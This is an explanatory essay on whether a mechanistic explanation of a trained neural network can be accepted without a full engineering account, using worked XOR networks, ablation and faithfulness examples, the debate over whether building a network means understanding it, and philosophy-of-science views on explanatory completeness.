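# Whether a mechanistic explanation of a neural network can be accepted without a full engineering-level account

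## What can be known about a trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write the code that does the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers it uses, sometimes billions of them. A company can therefore have every number in its model and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by examining and altering a network's internal parts. It is an open question how much else someone must know about a network before accepting an explanation of this kind.

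### Layers, weights and training

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A very common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the total is 0.87, which ReLU would leave unchanged.

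The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the data as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for each input.

Training starts from random weights and usually proceeds by gradient descent. The program measures how far an output is from the right answer, calculates how fast that error would change with each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the unit above should have produced 1. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, its first weight goes from 0.2 to 0.213, the other weights and the bias also shift slightly, and the output for the same input rises from 0.87 to 0.91. A language model makes trillions of attempts to predict the next word of a text during training, according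 to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Nobody assigns a function to any individual weight. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher interviewed for the article, compared the process to growing a tomato from seed, where the gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, transform the information at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the stream at any depth as the starting list plus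 everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, though its formula leaves out a rescaling step. The model uses the final list to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

### Construction, mechanism and prediction

Knowledge of construction is knowledge of a system's architecture, code, training data, training procedure and resulting weights. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts produce a stated behaviour, what those parts do and how they are connected. Predictive knowledge is the ability to say what a system will output, or how often it will produce a given output, even without knowing why. People often have one of these without the others.

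Developers can know how a neural network was built without knowing how it works. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can easily follow, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the same network has millions of weights. Anyone with a copy can inspect all of them and compute any activation, yet nobody could say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

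Being able to build a network allows a kind of prediction, since anyone with the weights can run it on one input at a time and read the output. But this doesn't predict the outputs for inputs that nobody has run. The training recipe alone is an even weaker guide. *Hyper-Representations* (2024), a study of the weights of large collections of networks, describes the relation between training choices and performance as non-linear, indirect and incomplete.

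People can predict a system's behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer, who predicted the position of Mars by interpolating between past observations in his tables. He had very little idea of the pattern behind the figures; Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation came later. Similarly, if testers put ten thousand questions to a chatbot and it refuses 3 percent of them, they can forecast how many of the next thousand questions of the same sort it will refuse, with no access to its weights or training data. Such forecasts are useful, and so are predictions that networks themselves make. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a network that accurately predicts experimental results may be useful even when scientists cannot explain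 how it arrives at them, though the paper denies that prediction alone is enough for deep understanding.

Researchers can also work out a mechanism while knowing little about how it formed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and that much of the work on how and why they form remains to be done. Researchers still need the network's weights, or at least some way to record and change its activations, but they can do without its training history.

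It is also possible to know a mechanism in a transformer without being able to predict the model's output, because a transformer adds up the contributions of many parts. For example, a text might contain the tokens A, B, C, A, B in that order. In small transformers, one attention head marks each position with the token that came just before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed B the first time, and so raises the probability of C. Someone who has established this about a large model knows something true about how it works, but can't conclude from it that the model will output C, since every other component adds to the same sum and some may lower C's probability.

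### Two networks that pass the same test

A network small enough to work through by hand can show exactly how predicting a network's output differs from knowing its mechanism. The exclusive or function, or XOR, takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the simplest type can compute XOR, but two layers can. The two networks below both compute it.

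Network A: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B: y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network A is a textbook standard. Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce it in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*. Its logic is "at least one input is on, and not both". Network B corresponds to another description of the task, "the first without the second, or the second without the first". O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions*, the answer key to a machine-learning textbook, lists both as correct solutions.

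| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: ReLU(x1 − x2) | B: ReLU(x2 − x1) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Networks A and B give identical outputs on the four inputs that the task defines. Network A adds the inputs and, if the total exceeds 1, subtracts twice the excess. Network B outputs the absolute difference between the inputs. Their outputs can differ on other inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, and for (3, 0), A outputs −1 and B outputs 3.

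Neither testing on zeros and ones nor knowing the training recipe would reveal that the two networks use different mechanisms. Both have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which makes nine weights and biases. Both also have zero error on the four examples, so gradient descent that reached either one would stop there. The same architecture, code and data are therefore compatible with both mechanisms, and the networks differ only in the values of the nine numbers. With so few numbers, a reader can see from the values what each network does, but with billions, reading the values is not enough.

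There are more than two candidates. The version of Network A in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook also applies a ReLU to the output, which changes nothing for the four test inputs but turns the −1 at (3, 0) into 0. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many rival explanations that fit a single small network trained on XOR. The same difficulty arises in large models, where the stakes are higher. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour on a test may compute it in radically different ways, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut. They differ at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, the representations and steps by which a system does its task.

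Knowing a network's mechanism helps predict its outputs on untested inputs. Someone who knows that A depends only on the total can tell, without running it, that (1.5, 1.5) will give −1 just as (3, 0) does, and someone who knows that B depends only on the gap can tell that (103, 100) will give 3. Within the tested range, knowing the mechanism doesn't improve predictions, because a four-line table already predicts perfectly. If the network will only ever receive zeros and ones, a user who cares only about outputs has no reason to ask whether it is A or B. The value of the explanation therefore depends on the input range, meaning the inputs on which someone has checked it or now wants to rely on it.

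### Two meanings of a full engineering-level account

A full engineering-level account of a neural network can mean a complete record of its code, data and weights. This record exists for any network whose developer has kept the files. It is more exact than the records of most machines, and anyone who has it can repeat every multiplication behind an answer. If a sceptic required only this record before accepting a mechanistic explanation, the demand would be easy to meet, but the record would not explain why the network gives the answers it does.

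A "full engineering-level account" can also mean a statement of what each part is for, like the one that comes with a locomotive's plans. The designer can say that a valve lets steam into the cylinder, because the designer put it there to do that. A mechanic who knows the valve's purpose can tell whether it is faulty and make a replacement. No such document exists for a trained network, because nobody designed its parts. There is therefore no specification for judging whether the value of any one weight is right or wrong.

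A *Guardian* editorial from New Year's Day 2019, quoted at length in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), similarly contrasted neural networks with a passenger jet, which is "consciously designed in all its details". The editorial argued that investigators can in theory reconstruct what happened at each step leading to an airliner crash, and why, whereas neural networks cannot be debugged in that way even in principle. This argument conflates the two meanings. Investigators can reconstruct every arithmetical step of a network's mistake, far more precisely than the steps of a crash, but they have no list of intended functions with which to identify the faulty step.

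Network A is an exception, with a full account in the demanding sense: h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 detects when both are on. It has this account because a textbook author chose the numbers for those purposes. Jurafsky and Martin say so, and add that in real examples the weights come from training. For a trained network, people would have to discover the functions of the parts afterwards, and some parts may have no function that fits in a sentence. Lillicrap and Kording describe success as having a language for describing networks that is good enough for engineers to write a powerful network directly, without training. They had no such language in 2019. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still counted incompleteness among the main limitations of mechanistic explanations.

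### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers produce explanations of single behaviours, usually in the form of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. One example is the pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence.

Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a neutral or unrelated value and seeing what changes. In Network A, setting h2 to zero changes the outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the last is wrong, which fits the idea that h2 handles the case where both inputs are on. But zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Replacing h2 with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, changes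 the outputs to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of them wrong. The choice also matters in language models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when everything outside a circuit is replaced, 33 percent of predictions are preserved if the replacement is zero, and 3 percent if it is a value taken from another input.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a proposed explanation reproduces what the network itself does, under a stated test. Without it, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns, an explanation can look plausible and still misdescribe the computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common formula, in which ablation means putting in average values:

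faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the whole network − score with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 is perfect, but Network A shows that part of a network can reach it while giving wrong outputs. Let the score be the average output on the two inputs that should give 1, minus the average on the two that should give 0. The whole network scores 1. With both hidden units ablated, the output is always 0.5, so the score is 0. If we keep h2 and hold h1 at its average, which is 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The score is again 1, so the faithfulness of h2 alone is 1, even though two of its four outputs are wrong. One is too high by 1 and the other is too low by 1, so the errors cancel in the average. How informative a faithfulness figure is therefore depends on the score, the inputs and the replacement values used to calculate it.

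*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the success of new tools for observing networks has widened the gap between seeing a feature inside a network and understanding the computation. For the two small networks, one more measurement closes that gap. On the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1 in Network A and 0 and 0 in Network B, so an observer can tell which network it is without knowing how it got its weights. For a language model, there is no such short list of candidates, and nobody can check every input. How much must people know about how such a model was built, and how well and over what range of inputs must they be able to predict its outputs, before they can accept an explanation of its mechanism?

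## Whether knowing how a network was built is enough to understand it

A developer with a network's code, training data and weights knows everything about how it was built. Some researchers hold that this amounts to understanding the network, and that the claim that nobody understands these machines is a mistake or marketing. If they are right, a mechanistic explanation provides no understanding that was missing, and it hardly matters how much evidence someone demands before accepting one.

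### The case for yes

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to what they call mysterianism about machines. Mysterianism is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They argue that applying it to neural networks is a blunder, because people designed and built these systems and so know their mechanistic structure. People also know what each network is for and which mathematical function it is trained to approximate. For a network that labels photographs, this function maps each training photograph to its label. They say that calling such a system a black box is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", since the air of mystery helps to sell AI.

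They compare a network with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. With two inputs, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

Statisticians understand this formula, and a unit in a neural network does almost the same arithmetic. Guest and colleagues ask why someone who understands one unit would not understand a network of hundreds or thousands of them.

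They also deny that unpredictable behaviour is a sign of ignorance. Physicists understand the double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), whose equations a physics student can write down, even though a tiny change in its starting position soon leads to a completely different motion. Engineers also cannot fully predict or control how their databases behave. On this view, the only thing people do not understand about a network is the data it stores in compressed form, just as a database engineer may know nothing about the customers in the records.

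A post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM shares this view. It calls deep learning a "white box" whose workings are known exactly, and attributes its apparent mystery to our failure to force the results into familiar concepts. The view also has some influence on research. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott recalls a reviewer who criticised a manuscript on how language models represent the meaning of words in context, on the grounds that researchers already know, more or less, how transformers work.

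Kroll (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a law and policy perspective in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that people can always understand a computer system through its design and its operation. Understanding a system through its design, which Kroll calls intensional understanding, means knowing what its makers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. For example, aircraft designers may start with the rule that a pilot's control must always move the matching surface of the plane, and so fit several actuators in case one fails. Knowing the rule explains the spare actuators. Understanding a system through its operation, or extensional understanding, comes from recording its inputs, outputs and consequences. Journalists at ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that produces risk scores for American bail decisions, and found that it wrongly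 rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

Kroll's paper makes a weaker claim about mechanisms than its title suggests. Kroll grants that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanistically, and that audits are not guaranteed to uncover a mechanism. But Kroll argues that whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and must be able to justify that decision. A company can be accountable in this way even if nobody knows why its model gave a particular answer.

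Kroll gives the example of a lending model that might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, and thinks reviewers should reject a model that relies on clothing. To do that, they first have to find out whether it does. If clothing is an entry on the application form, they can change the entry and run the model again. But if the model takes a photograph as input, no design document will mention clothing, and reviewers have to experiment to find out what in the picture affects the score.

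### Marr's levels and the chess engine

The usual reply to Guest and colleagues relies on Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is how it solves it, and the implementation level is its physical realisation, in neurons or silicon. Kelly stresses in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that understanding one level does not mean understanding the others. Kelly considers a language model's task (predicting the next token) and implementation (transformers running on parallel hardware) well understood, but its algorithm poorly characterised.

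azakai, in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, a 2026 reply to Guest and colleagues, illustrates the levels with a traditional chess engine, meaning a program that people wrote line by line. Its task is to pick good chess moves. Its implementation is code, in a language such as C++, running on a processor. In between, there are many ways it could pick a move. It might look up memorised positions, or calculate ahead and score the results, with perhaps three points for a knight and five for a rook.

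Suppose someone wants to beat a chess engine. Knowing its task doesn't help, because every chess engine has the same one. Access to the processor doesn't help either. But if the player learns that the engine calculates only three moves ahead, they can prepare a threat that takes four moves to appear. And if they learn that it relies entirely on memorised positions, they can play a few unusual moves to reach a position it hasn't memorised, where it will blunder.

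Anyone with a traditional chess engine's source code can find its search depth, because a programmer put it there. Knowing how the engine was built therefore includes knowing its algorithm. When developers train a neural network on chess, they specify the arithmetic and the examples, but no line of the code sets a search depth or determines whether the network will calculate ahead.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes experiments on the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The researchers used puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. They changed the network's activations one board square at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct move shifted. Changes on the squares where later moves of the best line would land had unusually large effects, as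 did setting a single connection in one attention head to zero. This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves when it chooses the present one, though the researchers say they do not have a good understanding of its exact algorithms.

A later study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. It also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that other habits learned in training can override the look-ahead. An opponent hoping to exploit a fixed limit on look-ahead would therefore need to know when it influences the move, as well as how far it goes. Leela's developers had the code and weights throughout, but they could not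 have learned any of this just by reading them.

### From one unit to many

The comparison with logistic regression fails for a mathematical reason. A logistic regression makes "yes" the more likely answer when z is above zero. To compute XOR, the function from the previous section that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, its weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- for (0, 0): b ≤ 0
- for (1, 0): w1 + b > 0
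- for (0, 1): w2 + b > 0
- for (1, 1): w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Networks A and B, with two hidden units each, compute XOR.

The extra power also makes the networks harder to interpret than logistic regression. In a logistic regression, raising x1 by 1 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by e^w1, whatever the other inputs are. If w1 is 0.7, the odds roughly double, and a doctor can take that as the effect of x1. Networks A and B have no such number. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1 if x2 is 0, and from 1 to 0 if x2 is 1. The effect of one input depends on the other, and in a large network it may depend on thousands of others. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that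 sufficiently large networks can approximate very broad classes of functions. Knowing the arithmetic of each unit therefore rules out very little about what the whole network does.

Computer scientists have tried to measure this difference. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their outputs. One such question is which smallest set of input values guarantees the output, whatever the remaining inputs are. For example, suppose a unit has weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, outputs 1 when its total is at least 5, and receives four inputs that are all 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, because it contributes 5. For any single unit, a computer can find the answer quickly by ranking the inputs by their contributions and adding them from the top until the output is guaranteed.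 A multilayer network has no fixed ranking, because the contributions depend on one another. In the worst case, no known method is much faster than trying combinations of inputs, and 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10^30 combinations.

This result supports the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. But *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that finding which inputs settle the output becomes hard even for a single unit when the question covers every case instead of one given case. The problem then falls into the same complexity class for single units and multilayer networks. Yet few people would deny that we understand a single unit. Guest and colleagues could fairly reply that people understand many things about which hard questions remain. The results also describe worst cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse.

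The pendulum comparison has a similar limit. It shows that people can understand a system without being able to predict it, but it doesn't show that knowing the laws for one part is enough to understand a large collection of parts. Physicists knew how individual particles move and collide well before statistical mechanics explained how gases behave, and that explanation was a real advance.

A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas without the positions of its countless atoms, and something similar might be possible for networks. Lillicrap and Kording consider this analogy for brains and think it soon breaks down. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of an animal's whole life. The units of a trained network resemble brain cells in this respect, since each has its own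 weights, which depend on the whole course of training.

### Short recipes and long results

Lillicrap and Kording accept part of the case that knowing how a network was built is enough to understand it. They think that knowing a system's learning rule, architecture and objective is much more useful for changing it than knowing only its architecture and finished weights. But they argue that the trained network may have no short description.

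Lillicrap and Kording's simplest contrast is between tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go. Centuries of instructional books capture some of the game, but any small set of rules leaves out much of what would help a player improve. Networks that recognise photographs seem to be closer to Go. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

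One possible reason networks are hard to understand, even when we know how they were built, is that the world they learn from is full of unrelated facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them one by one. A few pages of training code can therefore produce a network too complex to summarise that briefly.

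The argument is a conjecture, as its authors recognise. Failed attempts at compression show only that nobody has found a short description, not that none exists. A long list of facts may also come with a simple method for using them. A dictionary has many entries, but one sentence can explain how to look up a word. Guest and colleagues mean something close to this when they say that only the stored data is not understood.

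A trained network differs from a dictionary or a database, where someone designed a lookup method that is separate from the contents. The network's weights determine both the contents and how they are looked up, and nobody wrote a lookup rule. azakai argues that asking how a network compresses its data again raises the question of which algorithm it uses. As a small example, Networks A and B fit the same data by different methods.

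People often say that neural networks are "grown, not built", as in Wattenberg's comparison with a tomato plant. Trott has mixed feelings about the phrase. It conveys that engineers set the data, objective, architecture and starting weights without choosing the mechanisms that result, but it doesn't specify what the engineers don't know. Trott instead imagines a machine of cogs and levers. Engineers train it to give off certain patterns of exhaust and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They know every cog and what they trained the machine to do, but not which cogs steer it.

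The word "grown" can also mislead by making networks sound as hard to examine as living things. Researchers who have a network's weights can record every unit, restore the network to an earlier state and change one unit at a time, which a biologist cannot do with the cells of a plant. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that AI developers are in an odd position, because people normally reverse-engineer products whose makers won't explain them, whereas AI developers have to reverse-engineer their own.

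### Creel's three forms of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that "understanding how a program works" can refer to: functional transparency (knowing which algorithm the program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code realises that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data). Someone can have any one of these without the others.

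Functional transparency applies twice to machine learning, once to the algorithm that trains the network and once to the algorithm the network learns. Developers know the first, but Creel concludes that for all but the smallest networks they do not know how the second produces its results. Other software, such as a program called LIME, can supply a partial substitute for this knowledge. For a medical diagnosis, LIME fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for similar patients and uses it to produce a short list of reasons, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue for flu. The list can help a doctor judge the diagnosis, but it is not a mechanistic explanation, because the network did not use that formula.

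Structural transparency requires more than readable code. In most software, a map of the parts and their connections provides much of it, because each part has a recognisable job. A neural network's parts are its units, which are simple and extremely numerous, so a map of them explains little. An engineer can trace every unit's response to one photograph and still not know how much each contributed to the output, or why another network would have produced a different one.

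Hand-written programs can fail these tests too. Climate models accumulate patches that make them run but have no basis in theory, and these patches can alter the algorithm the model was supposed to follow. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, found previously unknown coding errors. These cases support Guest and colleagues' claim that neural networks are not unique, but they undermine the inference that we understand a system because we built it, since that inference fails even for programs that involve no learning.

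Run transparency is the easiest of the three for a network's owner to obtain. The owner can save the input, the weights, any random numbers and the details of the hardware, and then repeat the calculation. But training is also a run, and an owner who has the training data may still not know how it affected the network. Google researchers once generated images that showed what an image-recognition network associated with the word "dumbbell". The images contained forearms and biceps as well as weights, and the researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency. The photographs were already available, but without the generated images the researchers would probably not have noticed that the network had learned to use arms to identify dumbbells.

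### Words and facts

Much of the dispute is about the word "understand", which Guest and colleagues rightly complain is not a technical term in these debates. They use "mechanism" to mean the structure and arithmetic that engineers specified, while interpretability researchers use it to mean the parts that produce a given behaviour and what those parts do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes researchers at Anthropic who say that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not "why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". Guest and colleagues could accept nearly all of that and object only to calling the remaining gap a failure to understand. Kelly similarly thinks that rival theories of language models disagree about levels of description, not about facts.

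What Leela's developers know can be described without the word "understand". They know its architecture, its weights and the operation of each unit. They did not learn from this how many moves ahead its network processes, and researchers had to run experiments to find out even part of the answer. Someone who says that the developers understood the network all along can accept both facts, but must then also accept that a person can understand a network and lack information that would help to beat it.

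Other parts of the dispute are factual. Guest and colleagues describe networks as statistical models that can provide only correlations, and as things that house data. The experiments on Leela count against taking this literally. The weights may fairly be called a compressed record of chess games, but that description gives no reason to expect that changing an activation on the square of a later move will alter which move the network makes now.

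The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that researchers who study the inside of models at leading AI companies flatly rejected this. Developers do know a model's architecture and arithmetic, but that does not make the claim true, because the claim was about the logic behind the model's conclusions.

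Whether large networks have a short description at the algorithmic level is also an open empirical question. Gyges expects such descriptions to become harder to find as networks improve, because the only correct explanation of a perfectly optimised system, with nothing wasted, would be the whole system. If that is even roughly right, any explanation of a large network that is short enough to read will leave out something that affects its outputs.

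## How complete a mechanistic explanation has to be

If every readable explanation of a large network leaves something out, anyone who accepts one has to judge which omissions matter. Philosophers of science have debated this problem since about 2000, often using nerve cells as the example. One group, the new mechanists, holds that scientists explain what a system does by describing its parts, what the parts do and how they fit together. Critics doubt that anyone can use this rule to separate good explanations from bad ones or to decide when to stop adding detail.

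### The equations of the nerve impulse

At rest, a nerve cell has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its outer membrane. When the cell fires, the voltage jumps to about +35 millivolts, drops below its resting level and then recovers. This happens because the membrane briefly lets through sodium and potassium ions, which carry electric charge. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current, I, across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

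I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + G_L·(V − V_L)

The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leakage of other ions. V is the voltage relative to rest, and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which the three ion currents stop. Each G is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily the ions can pass. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine what fraction of the maximum potassium and sodium conductances is reached. If h is 1, the sodium conductance is 0.5³, or an eighth, of its maximum when m is 0.5, and 73 percent when m is 0.9.

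Hodgkin and Huxley could use this equation to derive the impulse's shape, the stimulus needed to set it off, its speed along the fibre and much else, and they won a Nobel Prize. But as the philosopher Carl Craver stresses in *When mechanistic models explain*, they denied that they had explained the impulse. They had a mechanism in mind, in which m³h was the probability that three particles in the membrane had moved into position and that a fourth was not in the way, but they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They had used two variables for sodium because that made the curves easier to fit, and they thought that very different equations might have predicted the data equally well. Similarly, someone who has only the four-line table for XOR cannot tell whether it came from Network A or Network B.

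They also had a partial explanation, which Craver calls a sketch. They knew that the current consisted of ions crossing the membrane, and that changes in the membrane let them cross. This explains why the voltage rises and falls, but not why the membrane changes when it does. Finding that out took decades. Into the early 1970s, prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about the mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the channels, which are proteins that change shape.

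Craver wants more than prediction because someone who knows a mechanism can work out what will happen after a change that nobody has tried. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli, chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut, which kept it clear of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they still pushed from the farther end, so they seemed not to know why their rule had worked.

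None of this requires an ideally complete description, which would include everything relevant to every aspect of the impulse. Craver thinks such a description would be too unwieldy to use. An explanation can instead be pragmatically complete, meaning it gives the person asking what they need. Its gaps should still be visible, and words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide them. For example, "This attention head processes the subject of the sentence" explains very little without an account of what the head does with the subject.

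### Which details count

If filling in a sketch improves it, every further detail might seem to improve it too. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, quotes the mechanist Kaplan's phrase "the more detail, the better", but adds that Kaplan did not mean irrelevant detail. Critics argue that all mechanists are committed to this view, and that it misdescribes science because real explanations usually leave out much of what scientists know about a mechanism.

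Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a precisely stated contrast. For example, someone could ask why Network A outputs 0 rather than 2 for the input (1, 1). The hidden unit h2 is relevant because the output would be 2 without it, but the make of the processor is irrelevant because the network would give the same output on a different one.

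Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, argue that this reply needs changes to avoid three problems. One is the Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem. Judging by its name, the difficulty is that if each contrast has its own mechanism, even a tiny network has a great many. They also point out that it remains unclear how to decide what is relevant to a contrast. For example, suppose we ask why Network A outputs 1 rather than 0 for (1, 0). On this input h2 is already zero, so ablating it to zero changes nothing and it looks irrelevant, but ablating it to its average halves the output, which makes it look relevant. To decide which details are relevant to a contrast, we therefore also have to specify which changes to the network we are considering.

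Kohár and Krickel also raise, and try to answer, a "vertical" version of the charge. Even if researchers list only the relevant parts, each part has parts of its own, and it is hard to say why they should stop at one level and not go down to the next. For networks, the lowest levels are easy to dismiss. Engineers can move a network to different hardware and get practically the same outputs, so the transistors do not help to explain why it gives one output rather than another. It is harder to choose between whole layers, attention heads, single units and combinations of units.

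In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), Tudor Baetu asked how anyone can show that an explanation has left out nothing relevant. Baetu proposed simulating the mechanism with only the parts and properties the explanation lists, to see whether the simulation can produce the phenomenon. Interpretability researchers run a similar test on the network itself when they ablate everything outside a circuit.

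### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes the more basic objection that mechanists have not said what makes one set of parts better than another. The example is a neuron's capacity to release chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, the arriving chemicals open channels in the membrane, charged ions rush in, and this opens further channels along the cell. Bad explanations of the same capacity are easy to write. One treats a slight vibration of the membrane as a cause, although it is only a side effect. Another describes every atom. A third divides the neuron into four large chunks and states that each chunk changes the next.

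The explanation by chunks is true, and the chunks pass Craver's tests for real parts. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with several kinds of instrument and can alter one quarter to affect another, and quarter-neurons exist in healthy cells. Craver also requires parts to have stable properties, and Franklin-Hall argues that many arbitrary chunks have properties as stable as the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

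Anyone can do the same with a language model by dividing its 32 layers into four blocks of eight and truthfully saying that each block changes what the next one receives. This explanation is useless because it answers almost no questions about what would happen if something were different. But explanations vary in how many such questions they answer, and comparing them this way does not always identify a single best set of parts.

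In Network A, for instance, the output is h1 − 2·h2, where h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 detects when both are. The same network can be described using u = h1 − h2 and v = h2, which makes the output u − v. For inputs of zero and one, u is 1 when at least one input is on, and v is 1 when both are. Both descriptions fit the same nine weights and biases and give the same outputs, but they give different results when the part that detects "both on" is removed. For (1, 1), setting h2 to zero while holding h1 fixed gives 2, but setting v to zero while holding u fixed gives 1. Since both descriptions are correct, an ablation result has no meaning unless the parts are specified, along with what stays fixed.

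### Why some omissions are improvements

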